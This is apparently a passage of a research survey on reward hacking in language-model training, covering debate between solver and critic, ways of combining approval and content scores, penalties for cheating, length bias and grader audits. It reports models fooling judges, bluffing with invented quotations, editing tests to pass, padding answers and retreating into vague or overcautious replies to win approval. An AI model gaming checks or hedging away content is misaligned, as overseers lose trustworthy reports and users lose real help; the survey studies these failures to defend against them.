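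An evaluator can err by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. The reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' study seem more prone to the first error when a proposal is very novel, though nobody knows which of those proposals were good. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were more prone to the second, since they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers to story questions after the model was trained. The judges that approved a colon or an empty opening phrase were an extreme case of this.

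It also matters whether the author is allowed to say less. A weaker statement is safer because the stronger one entails it, but Wen and colleagues' models had to choose one of two answers and argue for it, so they couldn't improve their chances by being vague. A chatbot that can refuse or hedge is able to say less, and if its evaluator distrusts anything unfamiliar, that will usually be easier than learning to persuade.

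Finally, a model is more likely to learn to do the task well if it is able to and the evaluator can recognize when it does. In Chandna and colleagues' version of the story task, access to the story made it possible for the model to find the right answers and for the reward model to check them.

### Helping evaluators check more

An overseer who can check more has to choose less often between rejecting good work and trusting bad work. The simplest ways to help are to give the overseer more time or divide the work into smaller pieces. An overseer can also consult someone better informed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a research team or a prediction market could estimate how useful a step will be. But traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal of nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the trick.

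In *debate*, a second model helps the evaluator by arguing against the first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. The same model played both the solver and a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge read both sides and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

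Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and later almost all of them did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without a critic it fell as training continued. On a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid that drop.

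They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Debate with one critique then worked less well. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the judge's weaker reasoning and brought accuracy almost back to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge.

The critic can fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections.

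A model that can identify the right answer may still fail to get it approved. Its ability helps only if the judge changes its verdict for good reasons. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

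Kenton and colleagues have yet to test debate on tasks without clear right answers. Every solution to their mathematics problems had to end in a definite answer, so the solver couldn't avoid criticism by claiming less, as it could when answering a medical question. The critic in this design is rewarded for convincing the judge that something is wrong, and it would find more to criticize in a full answer about dizziness than in the advice to stand up slowly.

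## How can a reward make it costly to give up content?

The obvious way to stop a model from giving up content for approval is to score both. How well this works depends on how the developer combines the scores, because some combinations still let the model sacrifice nearly all of its content for a little more approval.

### Three outputs under five rewards

Suppose a model can produce one of three outputs. Approval, *A*, is the chance that the evaluator passes the output, and content, *C*, runs from 0 to 1. The trivial output has *A* = 1.0 and *C* = 0.1, the substantial one has *A* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.8, and the overclaiming one has *A* = 0.3 and *C* = 1.0. The table shows how each output would score under different rewards, with the highest score under each reward in bold.

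| Reward | Formula | Trivial | Substantial | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | *A* | **1.00** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.2 | *A* + *wC* | **1.02** | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 1 | *A* + *wC* | 1.10 | **1.50** | 1.30 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 3 | *A* + *wC* | 1.30 | 3.10 | **3.30** |
| Product | *A* × *C* | 0.10 | **0.56** | 0.30 |
| Minimum | min(*A*, *C*) | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
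| Zero for trivial outputs | *A* if *C* ≥ 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| Approval threshold | *C* if *A* ≥ 0.6, otherwise ineligible | 0.10 | **0.80** | Ineligible |

The weighted sum ranks the substantial output above the trivial one when 0.7 + 0.8*w* > 1 + 0.1*w*, which means *w* > 0.43, and above the overclaiming one when 0.7 + 0.8*w* > 0.3 + *w*, which means *w* < 2. A weight below this range will train the model to say almost nothing, and a weight above it will train the model to claim too much.

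The product needs no weight, and it equals the output's expected value under the assumptions of the second section's model. Under a weighted sum, giving up 0.1 of content always lowers the reward by 0.1*w*, however little content is left. Under the product, approval must double to make up for halving the content. The substantial output, with approval of 0.7, earns a reward of 0.56. Approval can't exceed 1.0, so no output with content below 0.56 can earn more, however safe it is.

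### What happens to weighted sums in training

In their survey of rubric-based training, Shan and Shao write that a weighted sum lets a developer see what each criterion contributed and change its weight directly. But they find that the result depends on weights chosen before anyone knows which outputs the model will learn to produce.

Sometimes no weight makes the substantial output score above both alternatives. Suppose the model can produce a fuller safe output, with *A* = 1.0 and *C* = 0.5, and a more persuasive overclaim, with *A* = 0.5 and *C* = 1.0. The substantial output now beats the safe one only if *w* is above 1, and beats the overclaim only if *w* is below 1. At 1, all three tie. Multiplying *A* by *C* still favours the substantial output, which scores 0.56 against 0.50 for each of the others.

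Adding up scores also lets a model collect the easy ones and neglect the hard one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a reward that gave equal weight to the right answer, the right format and a suitable length. In five training steps, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earned 2 points each but would have earned none if the scores had been multiplied. By the end of training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.5% on three sets of problems, down from 55.9% before.

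Their remedy still sums the scores but changes their weights during training, giving more weight to any score that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. The same model reached 60.7% with this method. Format and length scores ended up lower than with fixed weights, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

Giving the neglected score more weight may not help. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with equal weights beat all the unequally weighted versions on every measure of quality, including the ones they emphasized. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to steer, but improving one measure this way always made another worse.

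Overlapping scores also cause a problem. If a rubric has one criterion for depth and another for level of detail, a weighted sum counts much of the same content twice. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct for this overlap mathematically. Their correction can give a score a negative weight, and when two scores were almost identical, training drove down the one with the smaller weight. A developer who used this method on a small content bonus could therefore penalize content.

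### Paying for extras only when the main job is done

A developer can multiply the secondary scores in a reward by the most important one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training failures, describes a model that searched documents to answer questions. Its reward instead added a correctness score to credit for using the retrieved text, then deducted points for excessive or repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

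The replacement reward was

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,b \qquad \text{where } \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

Here *f* is correctness, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the total of the other terms. The multiplier *f*σ(*f*) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a right one. A wrong answer therefore gets no credit for looking well researched. According to *What Broke & Why*, this stopped the reward hacking, and a comparison run without the multiplier did worse. As a side effect, the multiplier also cancels the deductions for a completely wrong answer, because *b* includes them.

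In *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, multiplying the rewards beat averaging them by 3.3 points on visual mathematics problems. OpenAI's safe-completion training also multiplies its rewards. None of these results comes from a test designed to measure whether models give up content, but they support the idea that a model should not be able to make up for leaving out something essential by adding extras.

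### Where products and minimums fail

Both forms fail if the content grader scores empty work too high. If it gives the trivial output 0.6 for content instead of 0.1, the product is 0.60, which beats the substantial output's 0.56. The minimum, which MetaRubric uses for each criterion, still ranks the substantial output above the trivial one, but it fails once the mistaken score passes 0.7. The product is especially sensitive to errors in the trivial output's content score because it multiplies each error by approval. An error of 0.2 changes the trivial output's reward by 0.20 but the overclaiming output's by only 0.06.

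Random errors matter less for the product, since they average out over many outputs if the two scores err independently. But they can lower the average minimum, because an error in either score can pull it down. If each score is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, the substantial output's minimum averages 0.63 instead of 0.70. A thinner output with *A* = 1.0 and *C* = 0.65 averages 0.64, so it scores higher on average.

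The minimum also depends on the two scores having comparable scales. If a strict grader divides every content score by three, the substantial output's minimum falls to 0.27 and the overclaiming output ranks first with 0.30. The product falls by the same factor for all three outputs, so their order doesn't change. The minimum also gives no reward for adding more content once the content score exceeds the approval score.

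Multiplying a reward by approval can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If a task is so hard that almost every attempt gets zero approval, the product is zero too, and every advantage in the group vanishes. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving partial credit, starting with easier tasks, or fine-tuning on good examples before using this kind of multiplier.

Multiplying many scores together also makes a reward fragile. If a developer multiplies ten scores and a good answer gets 0.9 on each, its reward is only 0.35. Shan and Shao warn that one score set too low can ruin the reward for the whole answer. A developer can avoid most of this by averaging the approval criteria into one score and the content criteria into another, then multiplying the two.

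### Zeros and penalties

SpecRL gives trivial specifications a reward of zero. This is simple and removes the worst outputs, but it doesn't penalize those that barely meet the threshold. In the example, where the threshold is *C* = 0.2, an output with *C* = 0.2 and *A* = 0.95 would earn 0.95 and beat the substantial one.

A penalty is a milder version. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on a different kind of reward hacking. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write each answer in a file. A test that the models could edit then checked the file. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on examples, about 1.2% of which showed cheating, and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, it cheated 96% of the time.

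Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 point for an honest pass, 1 − *p* for a pass obtained by cheating and 0 for a failure, where *p* is the penalty for cheating. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it earns more than cheating on average only when *q* is above 1 − *p*. With a penalty of 0.25, the model would have to solve more than 75% of problems honestly to earn more than it would by cheating. With a penalty of 0.75, it would have to solve more than 25%. Larger penalties suppressed cheating faster, but even the smallest brought it below 20%. Comparing answers within a group probably helped, because a cheating answer scores below the group's mean when the others are honest passes.

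The effect of the penalties also carried over to other programming tasks. As the penalty rose, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

Telling the model not to edit the test reduced cheating even faster, but the model also solved fewer problems. The share it really solved fell to zero with the stricter of two warnings and settled near 40% with the milder one. With penalties, that share recovered and kept improving. A developer who measured only cheating would have chosen a warning that left the model unable to solve the problems. The best result, about 78%, came from removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

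A program can detect an edited test by comparing two versions of a file, but no check that simple exists for an answer that says too little. A penalty for such answers can therefore be only as good as the grader's ability to detect them.

### Maximizing content above a threshold

Instead of setting a price for content, a developer can decide how much approval is enough and ask for as much content as possible beyond that:

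$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[A] \ge \tau$$

Here π is the policy, τ is the threshold, and 𝔼 is an average over the policy's outputs. Safe RLHF has this form, with helpfulness in place of content and a limit on predicted harm in place of the approval threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the full Safe RLHF formula, which also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

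If every output has to meet the threshold, the substantial output wins when τ is above 0.3 and at most 0.7. At 0.8, only the trivial output qualifies. A threshold is easier to discuss than a weight, because the people who will use the outputs can understand "at least six in ten must pass".

A model can exploit a threshold on average approval. At τ = 0.6, the substantial output's approval is above the threshold, so the model can raise average content from 0.80 to 0.85 by overclaiming a quarter of the time, which brings average approval down to exactly 0.6. Some users then get excellent work while others get claims that will probably fail.

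In practice, algorithms usually turn the threshold back into a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method, which adjusts the weight on the constrained score during training. In the example, the reward would be *C* + λ*A*, with λ rising while approval is too low and falling once it is high enough. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a safety experiment in which the weight rose until the model met the limit on harm, then fell. A looser limit produced more helpful but less harmless answers. The developer no longer has to guess a weight but still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

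### Subtracting a stock answer changes nothing

Subtracting the score of a stock answer, such as "Please consult a professional", from the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change how the answers rank. The subtraction is meant to give the model credit only for what it adds. In the example, if the trivial output is the stock answer, approvals of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0, −0.3 and −0.7.

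Group-relative training ignores the change completely, because subtracting the stock answer's score, *b*, also lowers the group's mean by *b*.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the same holds more generally for training that penalizes drift from a starting model. The best policy for a reward *R* gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

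where π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Subtracting *b* from every answer to a prompt multiplies all these quantities by the same number, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1. Raising negative scores to zero does change the reward, but in this example all three outputs would then get zero and the model would learn nothing.

### Using stock answers to test the grader

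Stock answers are much more useful for testing the grader before training. A developer can submit a blank, a refusal, a polite generality and an answer to some other question, and compare their scores with those of good answers. If "It's good that you pay attention to your body" scores nearly as well as a full answer about dizziness, the grader needs fixing. This test takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon.

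It won't catch a grader that rejects obvious stock phrases but accepts a fluent answer with the important part missing. To catch that, the developer can run a deletion test like Fan and Yoon's. A judge can pass this test and still reward padding, so the developer should also add filler to good answers and check that their scores don't rise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes both tests on five judge models. Every judge chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time. When the longer answer added only filler, three judges still tended to prefer it, one leaned towards the shorter answer, and one was almost neutral.

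Judges may also accept a model's claim to have met the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes regrading such responses with the judge instructed to ignore these claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marks as satisfied. Quotations also help in ordinary grading, because a program can check whether they appear in the answer.

### Can such tests predict what training will do?

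Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. Their programs decided whether to allow or block a request, using ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. A model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. A program could check all 124,416 possible cases and so list every smallest set of features that settled a decision.

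The true score combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (how much of a sufficient reason the model cited), and deducted points for excessive length or a wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues also built worse graders. One checked only the decision. Another checked whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, which they always are if the model cites all ten. A third measured only recall, so it also didn't penalize irrelevant features. Others used the correct rule but made random errors about which features the model had cited.

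Before training, they gave each grader pairs of prepared explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Grader | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
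| Exact | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| 5% random errors per feature | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Decision only | 50.4% | 0.714 |

The sufficiency grader rewarded padding. In its first run, it scored the trained model at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features, although three determined the decision. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on word count would have missed the problem.

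The decision-only grader was the worst at comparing explanations but did less damage. The model soon got full marks on nearly every decision, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors at a rate of 15% per feature corrupted about 80% of explanations and did roughly as much harm as the sufficiency grader, but the model didn't learn to exploit them. A language-model judge did well, with a final true score of 0.865.

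Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that, at the same rate of wrong preferences, graders that score too high do more damage than graders that score too low. They advise developers to add a precision term to rewards for recall or sufficiency, and to err towards strictness if they have to choose. In this task, a strict grader couldn't train the model to say nothing, because the model still had to cite reasons to score well. A strict grader of medical or political answers could easily train a model to leave content out, so developers who apply the advice there should also check for missing content.

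When they repeated the experiment with other models and software, training with the sufficiency grader again led to a lower true score than training with the exact grader in all ten runs, though in three the gap was small enough to be chance. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain why it was smaller. The tests before training seem good at identifying a harmful grader but not at predicting how much harm it will do.

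### How content rewards turn into length rewards

Length is the easiest sign of content to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) reported that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement of reinforcement learning from human feedback over ordinary fine-tuning. It attributed this mainly to reward models that had learned to favour long answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) compared two such models and found that the average correlation between reward and length was 0.19 in one and 0.06 in the other, so the size of the bias differed considerably between them.

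Later fixes didn't always remove the length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that an earlier method called ODIN mostly shifted the preference from very long answers to medium ones. Some newer reward models favor concise answers instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older model called DeBERTa picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise. A newer 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. A developer who expected the old bias and added a length penalty to the newer model would make its bias worse.

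Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion have brought back padding in another form. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger judge, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A content score that counts only what an answer includes tends to have this effect. The score also needs to deduct points for false or irrelevant material, but too large a deduction restores the incentive to say little.

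Penalizing length directly can move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

$$R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ set to zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. The penalty charges as much for a useful qualification as for filler, and a developer who checked only the length would have counted the training as a success.

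Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training. None came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can determine whether a method does this, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The developer has to look at what the model writes after training and track several features, such as confidence and flattery, alongside length and accuracy.

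### A second evaluator can be fooled too

The strongest reason to doubt all these rewards is that the content score comes from another evaluator. A model that learned to please a cautious reviewer can also learn to please a content grader by listing loosely related facts, claiming to be complete or guessing confidently, and multiplying the two scores doesn't correct the flaws in either.

Fooling two graders is harder than fooling one, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two content graders wrongly credits 10% of empty answers, and an answer needs credit from both. Only 1% of empty answers get through if the graders' errors are independent, but 10% still do if the errors are the same. Two prompts to the same judge model therefore help much less than a judge combined with a different kind of check, such as a program that runs tests or a reader that must answer questions from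 the output. Even then, training reinforces answers that fool both, so the share of empty answers that get through can grow.

Comparing graders during training helps show when this is happening. Yang and colleagues track the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. They watch for a widening gap between the two judges' scores, because a training judge that is always slightly generous produces a constant gap, which is little evidence of hacking. The comparison can't detect errors that both judges share.

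Outcomes in use are harder to fake because they depend on what the output was worth to somebody. Examples are whether a patent owner keeps paying fees, whether a program fails after release, and whether a user comes back with the same question. But these outcomes arrive late and reflect many other things. Users may also be satisfied with an answer because they don't know what it left out. And if a developer trains a model directly on these outcomes, the model can learn to exploit them too, for example by discouraging users from asking again.

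That leaves people, who can't read everything but can audit a sample. If 5% of the approved outputs are empty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Shan and Shao propose using automatic checks to decide when people should look. The grader scores the same fixed set of answers at intervals during training, and the developer calculates

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

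where *s*₀ are the original scores and *s*ₜ the current ones. If the drift passes a chosen limit, people audit the grader or the developer rewrites the rubric. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. It would detect a grader whose standards had changed, but not a model that had discovered a mistake the grader had been making all along, so auditors also need to read the model's newest and highest-scoring outputs.

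An auditor who sees only the advice to stand up slowly may pass it, as the cautious reviewer did, because nothing in it is wrong. Auditors can notice missing content more reliably if someone who knows the subject first lists what a full answer should contain, without seeing the model's answer.
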